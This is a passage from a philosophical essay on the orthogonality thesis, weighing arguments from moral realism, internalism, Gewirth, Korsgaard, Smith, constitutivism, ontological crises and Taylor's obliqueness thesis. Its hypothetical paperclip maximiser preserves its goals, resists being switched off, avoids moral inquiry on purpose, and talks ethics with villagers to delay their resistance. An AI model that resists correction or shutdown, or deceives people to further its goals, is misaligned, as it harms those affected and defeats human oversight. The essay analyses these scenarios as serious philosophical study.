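The 2020 PhilPapers survey covered academic philosophers' views on moral realism and moral internalism. Dung reports the answers of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is and how we could know about it. The shares below include everyone who accepted a view or leaned towards it. Externalists, who reject internalism, think that a person can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no motivation to do it.

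| View | Metaethicists | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65% | 62% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26% | 26% |
| Moral internalism | 41% | 41% |
| Moral externalism | 45% | 39% |

Support for internalism may be falling. According to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, it fell from 35 per cent in 2009 to 30 per cent in 2020 in a group of comparable departments, while support for externalism rose from 30 to 33 per cent.

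If 65 per cent of metaethicists accept realism and 41 per cent accept internalism, the share who accept both could be anywhere from about 7 per cent, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 41 per cent, if every internalist is also a realist. Multiplying the two shares gives 27 per cent, but that assumes a person's view on one question is unrelated to their view on the other. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the true figure below 27 per cent.

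*How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* avoids this problem by counting philosophers' individual published answers to an earlier round of the survey. About a third of those with definite views accepted realism, internalism and cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are statements that can be correct or incorrect. This share is higher than 27 per cent partly because the count leaves out the undecided. The post concludes that the other two-thirds accept the orthogonality thesis, but this doesn't follow. Some of that two-thirds may reject the thesis for reasons unrelated to morality. Some of the realists and internalists may think that a powerful mind could miss the moral truth, and others probably had only human beings in mind when they said that moral judgements motivate. The author accepted these criticisms and said that the share who accept the thesis might be anywhere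 from 50 to 80 per cent.

The survey also had no question about whether moral truths can be known. Häggström confusingly calls that condition "moral cognitivism", but the survey used "cognitivism" for the view that moral judgements can be true or false. 69 per cent of respondents said yes to that view, and someone who holds it can also believe that a superintelligence would get moral judgements wrong.

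### Judging a new goal by the old one

Defenders of the thesis don't usually dispute that a superintelligence would learn about morality. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Häggström points out that until it changes its goal, it can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce, so in most situations it will keep the one it has. This instrumental reason for an agent to keep its present final goals is called goal preservation.

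Häggström allows for exceptions like the villain with the scanner. A more powerful AI might promise the machine a huge number of paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threaten to destroy it if it refuses. The machine would obey, but only because it expected this to produce more paperclips, not because of any merit in preserving ecosystems.

Dung makes the same point with football. If he wants his team to win, he has a reason not to let that goal change, because he might then join the other side. This is convincing for changes that someone could choose to make, such as taking a pill that switches loyalties. But suppose a player discovers that his team has been bribing referees, and he stops wanting it to win. He doesn't stop in order to help the team win. A follower of Hume will say that he must already have wanted matches to be fair. An internalist can say that coming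 to see the team's behaviour as wrong was enough to move him.

Written out, the defence is:

1. Something can motivate an agent only if it serves a goal that the agent already has.
2. The machine's only final goal is to make paperclips.
3. Adopting a moral goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips.
4. So the machine would usually have no motive to adopt a moral goal.

The first premise is very close to the Humean theory of motivation, and a realist who accepts internalism denies the premise. If judging that an act is wrong is enough to motivate an agent, the judgement can give the machine a new motive whether or not this leads to more paperclips. The defence therefore begs the question against this realist. A defender could avoid this by offering independent arguments for the Humean theory, but those arguments would have to defeat internalism by themselves, and the orthogonality thesis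 would depend on the theory that Bostrom hoped to do without.

Goal preservation is a better answer to people who, like Müller and Cannon, claim only that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. Dung uses the argument this way and replies separately to internalists.

The defence also treats a change of goal as a decision that the machine makes after weighing the consequences. People rarely decide what to believe in that way. Someone who overhears a confession of murder can't choose to keep believing that the speaker is innocent, however convenient that would be. If moral beliefs bring motives with them, the machine might acquire a new goal while trying to predict what humans would do, without first using its old goal to evaluate the change.

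A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that a clever machine might foresee that learning the moral truth would change its goals. Until it learns that truth, it cares only about paperclips, so it has a reason to avoid any inquiry that might change it, much as a recovering gambler avoids casinos. It could learn of the danger by reading philosophers without working out which of them was right, and then deliberately stay ignorant of morality while being brilliant in other ways. This reply doesn't assume that only existing goals can motivate an agent. Realists would have to answer that no agent can become superintelligent while avoiding moral inquiry. They may be right, but the comparison with mathematics doesn't show it, because a person can avoid learning a theorem by never studying the field.

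### Häggström's exchange with Lindenfors

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine that maximises paperclips couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, by some more fundamental measure of value, and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it came across something worthier, and then to pursue that.

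By this reasoning, no agent could give up a final goal because of a moral discovery. If a nun lost her faith and left the convent, her final goal would always have been to serve God until something else seemed more worthwhile, rather than simply to serve God. We can describe people this way, but doing so doesn't show which agents are possible. Lindenfors could accept Häggström's wording and ask whether every superintelligence would have a goal with such a condition. If so, no superintelligence could be a true paperclip maximiser, and the orthogonality thesis would be false.

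Häggström's answer assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips. That assumption is part of the theory he is defending, and it would be undermined if the Tall Order turned out to be true. He came to see this problem himself, writing that his appeal to the assumption "has a bit of circularity to it". This is fair, and perhaps too mild, because Lindenfors had no reason to accept the assumption unless he already accepted the thesis.

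Häggström's admission of circularity applies to his answer to Lindenfors. He also says that the Tall Order, if true, would defeat most of his reasoning about how a superintelligence would reflect on its goals, but that isn't a further admission of circularity. An argument can fail if a rival view is true, even if the argument doesn't assume that the rival view is false. For example, a detective's case against the butler fails if the gardener did it, but the case may rest on good evidence against the butler rather than on an assumption that the gardener is innocent.

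Häggström ends by arguing that superintelligent AI poses a risk as long as the Tall Order might be false, because risk is a matter of probability. The forum critic gives moral realism a probability of 85 per cent and the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds, but still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 per cent. Like Danaher's advice to proceed as if the thesis is true, these arguments support caution but not the thesis itself.

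### The superintelligent amoralist

Dung grants internalists, for the sake of argument, that there are knowable moral truths and that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate. His reply, which doesn't rely on goal preservation, is to ask what they say about amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory and don't care about it. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers, gives others good ethical advice, and feels no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples.

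Externalists argue that internalism is false by pointing to amoralists, who seem to make moral judgements without being motivated to act on them. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that they sincerely judge anything to be right or wrong. They say that an amoralist who says "I ought to keep my promise" may mean only that other people call keeping it right, or may not fully grasp the concept. Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't predict how learning about ethics will affect anyone. Dung writes that this "is not comforting", because internalism is compatible with a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and immediately turns everyone into paperclips, as long as it hasn't made a sincere moral judgement.

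If internalism is true, everyone who makes sincere moral judgements has moral motives, but growing more intelligent may not give an agent either the judgements or the motives. Similarly, every grandmother must have had a child, but a childless woman doesn't become a grandmother by growing old.

Dung is right that internalism alone doesn't rule out the superintelligent amoralist, but the three premises together do, whatever kind of claim internalism is. If every superintelligence knows the moral truth, knowing it involves judging sincerely, and judging sincerely involves being motivated, then every superintelligence has moral motives. A superintelligence without moral motives would have to lack moral knowledge. Dung's reply therefore amounts to rejecting knowability, although he began by granting it.

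His example also shows why that premise looked plausible. "Knowing the moral truth" can mean being able to give the right answer to any moral question, or making sincere moral judgements in the internalist's sense. General skill at reasoning is good evidence that a superintelligence could give the right answers, but internalism applies only to sincere judgements. Someone who supports the premise in the first sense and then uses it in the second is equivocating on "know", which is the same mistake Müller and Cannon accuse the other side of making with "intelligence".

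*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* finds a similar ambiguity in "belief" and argues that it creates a false choice between internalism and externalism. A thin belief is just taking something to be true, while a thick belief also involves some emotional commitment to it. Most people, for instance, have a thin belief that they will die but live as if they didn't. A machine could have a thin belief that killing is wrong without caring, so the realist would need an argument that intelligence also produces thick beliefs.

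There is also some doubt about whether internalism is true. Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people would ordinarily say about cases like the professor's. Strandberg and Björklund tested non-philosophers' intuitions in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* and found surprisingly little support for the best-known versions of internalism. Ordinary intuitions can be wrong, but the finding matters because internalists often use them as evidence.

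### Would the amoralist lack some knowledge?

A realist can answer that the amoral machine can identify which acts are wrong but doesn't understand what is bad about them, while many humans do. If a superintelligence outperforms humans at every kind of understanding, a machine that lacks this understanding isn't a superintelligence.

Refusing to call a machine superintelligent because of a moral failing wouldn't make it worse at prediction and planning. To refute the orthogonality thesis, the moral realist has to show that the failing would harm those skills or that improving the skills would correct the failing.

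If there are moral questions that nobody can answer without caring about the answer, the realist has an objection to orthogonality that doesn't assume its conclusion. A comedy writer who has never found anything funny might still predict which new jokes will make an audience laugh as reliably as anyone else. In that case, there is no reason to think that getting better at predicting laughter would give her a sense of humour. But if she makes mistakes that other writers don't, her lack of a sense of humour limits her skill, and wanting to write better comedy would give her a reason to acquire one. The realist needs evidence that morality is like the second case, and a defender of orthogonality can suggest that the machine would make up for not caring by studying people who do.

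The forum critic's claims about pleasure suggest another way that moral knowledge might change an agent's goals. The critic argues that anyone who experiences pleasure realises it is worth pursuing, and that a machine that had never felt pleasure might try to experience it, just as humans would want to try an unknown sensation that many alien civilisations called good. But humans would try the sensation because they are curious or hope to enjoy it. A machine that cares only about paperclips would try pleasure only if it expected this to produce more paperclips, or if it already had the kind of motive that the critic is trying to explain.

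The argument faces a bigger problem if internalism is true only in a weaker form. Many philosophers accept a conditional version, in which moral judgements necessarily motivate people who are psychologically normal or, in other accounts, practically rational. A paperclip maximiser isn't psychologically normal, so the version that requires normality doesn't apply to it.

If the condition is practical rationality, the realist must add that a superintelligence would be practically rational. A defender of orthogonality will agree if "rational" is meant instrumentally, but an instrumentally rational machine can still be unmoved by moral judgements, unless instrumental rationality itself requires some concern for morality. If being rational includes responding to moral reasons, the defender has no reason to agree. One of the forum critic's readers objects that it is circular to argue against orthogonality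 by assuming that a sufficiently intelligent agent must be rational in this second sense. The objection is fair unless the realist has an independent argument for the assumption.

Sekatskaya builds a similar condition into the notion of a "genuine moral agent", arguing that if moral realism is true, a future AI that is such an agent will follow objective morality even when its designers order it not to. But Sekatskaya also says that a free agent can recognise an obligation and choose not to fulfil it. In that case, the AI would have a duty to be good, but we couldn't infer that it would do its duty. If "genuine moral agent" instead means an agent that does pursue the good, the prediction is true by definition, and we would still have to find out whether every superintelligence would be such an agent.

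## Arguments that rational agency itself rules out some goals

Other rationalists argue that anything that acts for reasons is already committed to certain principles, and that these principles rule out some goals. Their argument doesn't rely on moral facts that a superintelligence would have to discover. If they are right, a paperclip maximiser could work out that its goal was irrational just by thinking about what it means to act.

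Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, attributes to Hume the view that a system could have any degree of intelligence and rationality and still have arbitrary values. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers says that if Kant was right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, an explosion of machine intelligence would bring a "morality explosion" with it. The machines would presumably be benign, but their designers would find it harder to control the machines' values, since a later machine might reject its predecessors' values as irrational.

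This prediction needs two premises:

1. Reason rules out some final goals.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would be rational in the sense that premise 1 requires.

Chalmers points out that someone could accept the first and reject the second. Kant may have had in mind a special kind of rationality, "infused already with morality", which need not increase with intelligence. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also notes that discussions of AI tend to assume a design that keeps goals separate from reasoning, and that this design may not describe every AI or be an effective way to build one.

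*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay on Oxford University Press' blog, gives another reason to doubt premise 2. Even if rational desires converge, they may converge only among agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and a "myopic machine" might be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without being that kind of agent. A reader's comment on the essay adds that Kant's supreme principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If so, the principle might let a machine care about paperclips as long as it didn't make them out of people. A machine that always obeyed this rule, even when that meant making fewer paperclips, would no longer be a paperclip maximiser, but it could still have a very strange goal.

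The philosophers Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith have each defended a version of premise 1. How their arguments affect the orthogonality thesis depends on how demanding a standard of rationality they have to assume, and on whether a superb planner would have to meet it.

### From my needs to your rights

Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from the bare fact that someone is doing something on purpose. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, sets out the main steps, which the agent goes through in the first person:

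1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. That purpose is good, in my own sense of "good".
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to act at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to my freedom and well-being.
6. So other agents have a right to theirs.
7. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

In this argument, a right is a claim that others have a duty to respect. Gewirth concludes that every agent must accept the Principle of Generic Consistency or contradict itself. The principle requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect as well as their own.

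Steps 1 to 4 assume no moral view, and a defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept them. A paperclip maximiser can't make paperclips if someone switches it off. Kornai notes that Bostrom similarly argues that some instrumental goals are useful to agents with almost any final goal. Bostrom worries that such an agent would take what it needs from others, whereas Gewirth concludes that it must respect them.

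They disagree at step 5. A chess player needs to avoid checkmate to win. She will do everything she can to avoid it, but she doesn't conclude that her opponent has a duty not to checkmate her. She also knows that he needs to avoid checkmate just as much, and this gives her no reason to spare him.

Gewirth replies that an agent that denies having a right to its freedom must accept that others may interfere with it, and nobody who regards freedom as a necessary good can accept that. But "accept" can mean either regarding interference as permissible or being willing to let it happen. A chess player accepts that her opponent may checkmate her, because the rules allow it, but she still tries to stop him. A paperclip maximiser could likewise hold that nobody has any duties and still resist everyone who tried to switch it off.

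The word "right" raises the same problem. Suppose "I have a right to my freedom" means only that, judged by my purposes, others had better leave me alone. Then step 5 follows from step 4, and consistency requires step 6: judged by their purposes, I had better leave them alone. The machine can agree and carry on, because it doesn't share their purposes. Suppose instead that a right gives others a reason to leave me alone whatever they want. Step 6 would then restrain the machine, but step 5 would no longer follow from step 4. To derive it, Gewirth needs the further premise that one agent's needs give reasons to every other agent. That premise relies on a substantive account of reason, and someone who recognises only instrumental rationality has no grounds to accept it.

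Gewirth's argument isn't circular, since both sides can accept its starting points. But it has a gap, and the obvious premise for closing it would beg the question unless someone argued for that premise separately.

Kornai knows that the argument is controversial, and he quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who thought that Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find out where. Kornai proposes turning the book's 380 pages into a formal proof that a computer can check. Because humanity's survival might depend on the result, he wants a method that makes no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. If the proof succeeded, he writes, it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any machine able to understand it. A proof checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from the formalised premises, but whoever formalised them would first have to choose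 a formal meaning for "right", and that choice is what the two sides disagree about.

Kornai also compares Gewirth's principle to a theorem of geometry. No machine, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass, and he hopes to bind machines to ethics in the same way. The comparison fails because a machine that tries to violate someone's rights may well succeed, and the proof of Gewirth's principle would show at most that the machine had contradicted itself.

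Kornai acknowledges this difficulty, conceding that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live with it all the time. He tentatively suggests looking for a second theorem, which would show that no system of logic could prove more than its rivals unless it also proved Gewirth's principle. Machines that rejected the principle would then be weaker reasoners, and machines that accepted it could outcompete them. Such a theorem would give critics of orthogonality the link they need between reasoning ability and morality, but Kornai offers it only as a research goal. The machines would also have to recognise humans as agents, and Kornai worries that they might regard us roughly as we regard fish.

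Armstrong cites Kornai's argument as one reason the orthogonality thesis is worth defending. By Armstrong's measure of intelligence, a machine with inconsistent views about rights would be less intelligent only if the inconsistency made it worse at achieving its goals.

### Korsgaard on what makes someone an agent

Korsgaard is the best-known defender of constitutivism, the view that certain norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Someone who always moves knights along the diagonals isn't playing chess at all. Constitutivists think that an agent who systematically ignored the norms of rationality would similarly stop being an agent.

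According to Korsgaard, these norms include Kant's hypothetical imperative, which requires agents to take the means to their ends, and his categorical imperative, which requires them to act only on principles that could hold as universal laws. She includes both because she thinks acting involves more than having desires that cause movements. A person has to decide which desires to act on, and in doing so makes herself into a single agent who is the author of what she does. Korsgaard calls this self-constitution and thinks it requires principles. We can't avoid it, because choosing to do nothing is also a choice.

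In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues from this starting point to the value of other people. In outline:

1. A reflective agent can't act on a desire without endorsing it as a reason.
2. To endorse it, she needs some conception of who she is, for example a parent or a citizen.
3. She needs such a conception only because she is a reflective being, so she must value being one.
4. If she values this in herself, she must value it in everyone else who has it.

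According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, this leads to the view that rational beings confer value on their projects, and that their obligations come from regarding themselves as possible citizens of a "kingdom of ends". This is Kant's name for a community whose members never treat one another merely as means.

The argument relies on a substantive account of reason in two places. The first is step 1, because Korsgaard thinks that acting involves taking one's end to be good, not just pursuing it. A planner that compares its options by the expected number of paperclips and carries out the best one never takes its end to be good. Korsgaard can say that such a planner doesn't really act, but that doesn't stop it from making paperclips.

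It enters again at step 4, which resembles Gewirth's move from my rights to yours. Korsgaard supports the step by arguing that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so that your reasons can be reasons for me. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, explores the related idea that agency is essentially social. These arguments are independent, so Korsgaard doesn't simply assume that we must care about others. But a defender of the thesis can accept that reasons are public in the sense that anyone can understand them. A chess player has to understand why her opponent wants to castle, but she may respond by preventing it.

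### Would fully rational agents agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith proposes that what a person has reason to do is what a fully rational version of them would want them to do. A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes revising its desires until they are coherent and unified. Smith claims that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. He finds some encouragement in the agreement that moral argument has produced so far. He accepts that if fully rational agents wouldn't converge, there are no reasons of the kind he describes.

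This claim threatens the orthogonality thesis more directly than the arguments about rights and self-constitution do. Smith's standard includes knowledge and coherence, and a superintelligence would presumably have a great deal of both. If they were enough to make desires converge, we could expect superintelligent machines to end up wanting much the same things, whatever their designers intended.

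It is hard to see why making desires consistent and unified would lead every agent to the same goals. Agents that start with different desires can make them consistent and still want different things. People who argue about morality may come to agree because they start with many of the same desires. A machine that wants only paperclips doesn't share that starting point, and its desires could hardly be more unified. Smith's standard might count against Parfit's Tuesday man, whose preferences arbitrarily single out one day, but a paperclip maximiser treats all paperclips alike.

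Smith therefore needs a standard by which a coherent set of desires for paperclips is worse than a coherent set that includes other people's welfare. In later work he derives one from the idea of a good agent. According to Leffler's *Rationality, Shmationality* (2024), Smith holds that being good as an agent means being fully coherent. Smith argues that an ideal agent must want its own future reasoning to go well, and that caring only about its own reasoning would be arbitrary. But the distinction isn't arbitrary for a paperclip maximiser, which protects its own reasoning because that leads to more paperclips, while other agents' reasoning often leads to fewer.

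To call the distinction arbitrary anyway, Smith would have to judge the machine's end, which is a substantive use of reason. If being "fully rational" includes making that judgement, fully rational agents may well converge, but a superintelligence need not be fully rational in that sense. If it means only being "informed and coherent", a superintelligence might come close to that standard, but then we have little reason to expect convergence.

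### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objected to every form of constitutivism. He imagines a being that hears Korsgaard's argument and replies that it doesn't care whether it counts as an agent. It is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", something very like an agent but lacking whatever aim or principle agents necessarily have. The rules of chess bind people only if they have some reason to play chess, and the rules themselves don't provide that reason. Enoch thinks the same is true of the norms of agency. Constitutivists would have to find a separate reason to be an agent, so the nature of agency couldn't be the ultimate source of the norms that bind us.

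Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that agency differs from chess because it includes every other activity. Playing chess and giving up chess are both ways of acting. We also can't consider whether to be agents without already acting as agents, because considering reasons is something agents do. Even someone who takes a pill to fall asleep, and so stops acting for a few hours, has to decide that sleep is worthwhile and choose a way of getting it. So a shmagent that sincerely asks for a reason to be an agent is already exercising the agency it says it doesn't care about.

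*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defends a different reply, that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Similarly, parents have reasons to feed their children whether or not they had any reason to become parents.

Ferrero's reply works best against someone who demands a justification, because that person has joined the practice of giving and asking for reasons and can fairly be held to its rules. But he grants that agency is "ontologically optional", so beings entirely indifferent to its norms can exist. He also defends only the claim that agency is inescapable, and doesn't try to derive any particular moral principle from it.

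Leffler's renewed objection concerns beings that were never agents by the constitutivist's standards. An agent can't reason its way out of agency without using agency, but this point doesn't apply to them. His examples include Martians whose beliefs and desires cause their movements, as in the Humean theory of motivation, and who aren't committed to the categorical imperative. He stipulates that they are intelligent and knowledgeable and seem to deliberate. Leffler thinks that norms such as the categorical imperative, if they bind us, should also bind the Martians, and he objects that constitutivism can't explain why.

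Leffler then extends the objection to the norms of rationality themselves, including the instrumental norm against neglecting the necessary means to one's ends. He imagines beings that follow a slightly different rule, which makes an exception at two o'clock on Tuesday mornings. It would be very hard to tell them apart from us. If the ordinary rule has force because following it makes us agents, nothing explains why these beings should follow it too.

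Constitutivists could say that being an agent is valuable and being a shmagent isn't. Leffler replies that whatever makes agency valuable will sometimes make it better to be something slightly different from an agent. Suppose a murderer knocks every Tuesday to ask for a friend who is hiding in the house, and the categorical imperative forbids lying to him. A being that followed the imperative on every day except Tuesday could lie and save the friend. If the point of agency is to bring about happiness, for instance, it may be better to be that sort of shmagent. A paperclip maximiser could apply the same test using its own values, and would prefer whichever way of making decisions led to the most paperclips.

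### A machine that plans well and isn't an agent

Suppose a machine predicts the effects of its actions very accurately, picks the plan that yields the most paperclips, and demolishes a village to build a factory. It has never endorsed its goal or checked whether anyone could will its policy as a universal law. A constitutivist has to decide whether this machine is an agent before using it as a test case.

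In a thin sense, an agent is anything that pursues ends by choosing suitable means. The machine is an agent in this sense, and it would plan badly if it routinely ignored the means to its ends. But the requirement to choose suitable means includes no norm about how to treat villagers. In a richer sense, an agent endorses its ends as good and recognises reasons that it shares with others. Norms against demolishing villages might follow from this richer agency, but the machine doesn't have that kind of agency and doesn't seem to need it to make paperclips. An argument equivocates on "agent" if it uses the thin sense to claim that nobody can escape agency and the rich sense to derive respect for others.

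The machine may not be committed to any norm, even in the thin sense. A pocket calculator's answers conform to the rules of arithmetic, although it has no view about what it ought to answer. Leffler describes beings that usually take the means to their ends only because their desires happen to draw their attention to those means. A planner could also conform to the instrumental norm because of how someone built it. Good planning requires the right pattern of choices, so a constitutivist would have to argue that only a being committed to the norm could reliably produce that pattern.

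Constitutivists must also allow that people can act badly. If every serious violation of a moral norm meant that no action had taken place, a murderer would not have acted, and we couldn't blame him. Constitutivists usually respond that someone can be an agent and still fall short of agency's standards. But then the machine could be an agent that falls very far short of them. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with the machine being either a deficient agent or not an agent at all, since it requires only that the machine could exist.

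A constitutivist might answer that a superintelligence would reflect on its goals, as Müller and Cannon insist, and would then be giving and asking for reasons as we do. This is a better reply, but Häggström's answer to Müller and Cannon also applies to it, since the machine could judge its goal by the expected number of paperclips. The machine could also discuss ethics fluently with the villagers to delay their resistance, without treating anything it said as a reason. Ferrero's argument applies only to those who take part in such discussions sincerely.

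None of this proves that the machine is possible. Leffler stipulates that his Martians are intelligent, which is reasonable when he is asking which norms would apply to them. But citing the Martians as evidence for orthogonality would beg the question against anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on the norms the Martians lack. Ferrero's concession that beings can be indifferent to agency doesn't settle the matter either, because his examples include someone in a permanent coma, who doesn't plan at all.

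As accounts of what rational agents are committed to, these arguments mostly don't conflict with the thesis, since Bostrom's wording allows for an irrational paperclip maximiser. Korsgaard could be right about every being that acts in her sense, and Gewirth could be right that the maximiser contradicts itself, without the thesis being false. Smith's convergence claim does conflict with the thesis if full rationality requires only knowledge and coherence, but he hasn't shown that they are enough.

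A rationalist who uses these arguments against the orthogonality thesis needs premise 2, that a sufficiently intelligent system would also be rational in the richer sense. Assuming this premise begs the question, as it does in the argument from moral realism. A rationalist could instead try to show that nothing can be good at choosing means unless it is also subject to norms about ends. Korsgaard attempts this in her separate argument about the instrumental principle.

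## Objections that tie intelligence to goals without assuming moral truth

A critic could defeat the orthogonality thesis by showing that becoming very intelligent changes what an agent wants, or that certain skills come only with certain goals. The critic wouldn't have to show that a paperclip maximiser is wrong or irrational. Several critics argue along these lines, and their arguments could work even if there were no moral truths.

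### Goals whose terms go out of date

An agent has to define its goal in terms of its model of the world, and if it learns enough, it may discard that model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the result an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists and how it behaves. His example is a machine that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The machine now predicts better, but its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

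Designers could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own inputs, like AIXI's. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build a machine usually care about what it does to the world.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Suppose a utility function *U* gives a value to every state in the old model, and a function *φ* matches each state *s* in the new model to an old one. The agent can then value the new state at *U*(*φ*(*s*)). If *φ* matches a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, the agent averages their values, weighted by probability. De Blanc chooses the *φ* that changes predictions least. Translating a state into the old model, predicting there what an action would do, and translating the answer back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the new model directly.

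He tried this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A search program produced this translation, the best from ten runs:

| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old corridor |
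|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end gets a value of 1 and every other square gets 0, so the robot goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

That case is easy because the robot can see the right end. Suppose it had wanted to stand on square 3. By the same translation, square 4 is now worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the robot should go to square 4. But the old square 3 was both second from the right, which is now square 4, and third from the left, which is now the middle square. The robot never had a reason to distinguish the two descriptions, and its old goal doesn't settle which one it was pursuing.

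This is a problem for the defence from goal preservation, because an agent in this position can't keep its goal just by refusing to change it. Häggström's paperclip maximiser judges any proposed goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. The robot can't judge the two translations that way, because they give different accounts of what its old goal was.

Still, a crisis of this kind doesn't push goals towards anything good. De Blanc was writing for designers rather than attacking the orthogonality thesis, and he admits that his method is ad hoc and too slow for large models. Many goals also survive a change of theory. People went on wanting hot tea after physicists stopped thinking of heat as a fluid. And a machine could start out with an excellent model and a goal expressed in its terms, so the example doesn't refute the claim that some such agent could exist. It does count against assuming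 that a goal given to a simple machine will still be recognisably the same once the machine is brilliant.

### Neither independent nor convergent

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor uses ontological change as part of a broader objection to orthogonality. Taylor rejects both orthogonality and "diagonality", the view that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. On the oblique view, more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

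Taylor mainly argues against Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, according to which a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of achieving it. Taylor takes this to imply that the shortest program for an agent with such a goal is about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of the goal. But a goal that reuses concepts the agent already needs for thinking would take less extra code, so some pairings of intelligence and goals would be more natural than others. Taylor suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly the human level, but become more awkward to care about as a mind's picture of the world becomes much more realistic.

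One of Taylor's arguments starts from circular preferences, the example Geraschenko used against Yudkowsky. An agent with circular preferences will keep paying a little to swap one option for the next and end up where it started. Highly intelligent agents will tend to lose such preferences, while agents with little computing power can't calculate well enough to be fully consistent, so Taylor concludes that intelligence and preferences are correlated. This is plausible, but as Taylor accepts, consistency doesn't determine which utility function an agent has.

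Taylor also doubts that beliefs and values are separate parts of a mind. Suppose two planners at a paperclip factory are deciding whether to stockpile steel in case of a strike. The first thinks a strike is as likely as not and values every paperclip equally. The second thinks a strike is twice as likely as no strike, but values paperclips half as much if there is one. Stockpiling would yield 60 paperclips with a strike and 40 without, while doing nothing would yield none with a strike and 90 without.

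| Plan | First planner's expected utility | Second planner's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile steel | ½ × 60 + ½ × 40 = 50 | ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 40 = 33⅓ |
| Do nothing | ½ × 0 + ½ × 90 = 45 | ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 90 = 30 |

The second planner's totals are always two-thirds of the first's, so they will make the same choice whatever the options. Nobody could tell from their behaviour that they differ in both beliefs and values. Since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, and different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices, Taylor thinks values are unlikely to be independent of intelligence.

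Taylor considers this one of the weaker arguments and mentions an obvious reply, which is that some of an agent's starting beliefs might survive any amount of further thought, and these would behave like a goal. Taylor doubts that minds divide so neatly, and offers the example of logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It runs a betting market among a growing number of programs, and a theorem prover settles the bets. The axioms neither prove nor refute some statements, so the market's probabilities for those could end up almost anywhere, and in that respect they resemble final goals. But it is hard to know in advance which statements these are, and their probabilities keep shifting as the market makes them consistent with everything else. Taylor expects that a goal represented inside such a system would drift in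 the same way.

The argument isn't circular, because someone who believes in orthogonality can accept all of this about logical induction. But it is less clear how much the argument shows. Logical induction needs far too much computation to run on any serious problem, so it may be a poor guide to the minds people actually build. Taylor also cites evidence that people who think longer about ethics more often accept certain counterintuitive conclusions, but that could be because of the kind of people who choose to think about ethics for a long time.

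Even if Taylor is right, the weak form of the thesis is only "in doubt", in Taylor's words. Values could tend to shift and there could still be an agent whose values don't. Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are nearly diagonal, just three degrees apart, but doesn't know what question this answers. Taylor also denies that obliqueness implies that superintelligences would be good. Wei Dai points out in a comment on the post that aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values.

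### Learning about the world and learning to care about others

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, proposes a connection that is more specific and more hopeful than a drift in an unknown direction. He suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm or unfairness. If so, removing the second ability from a generally intelligent machine would seriously damage its ability to solve problems.

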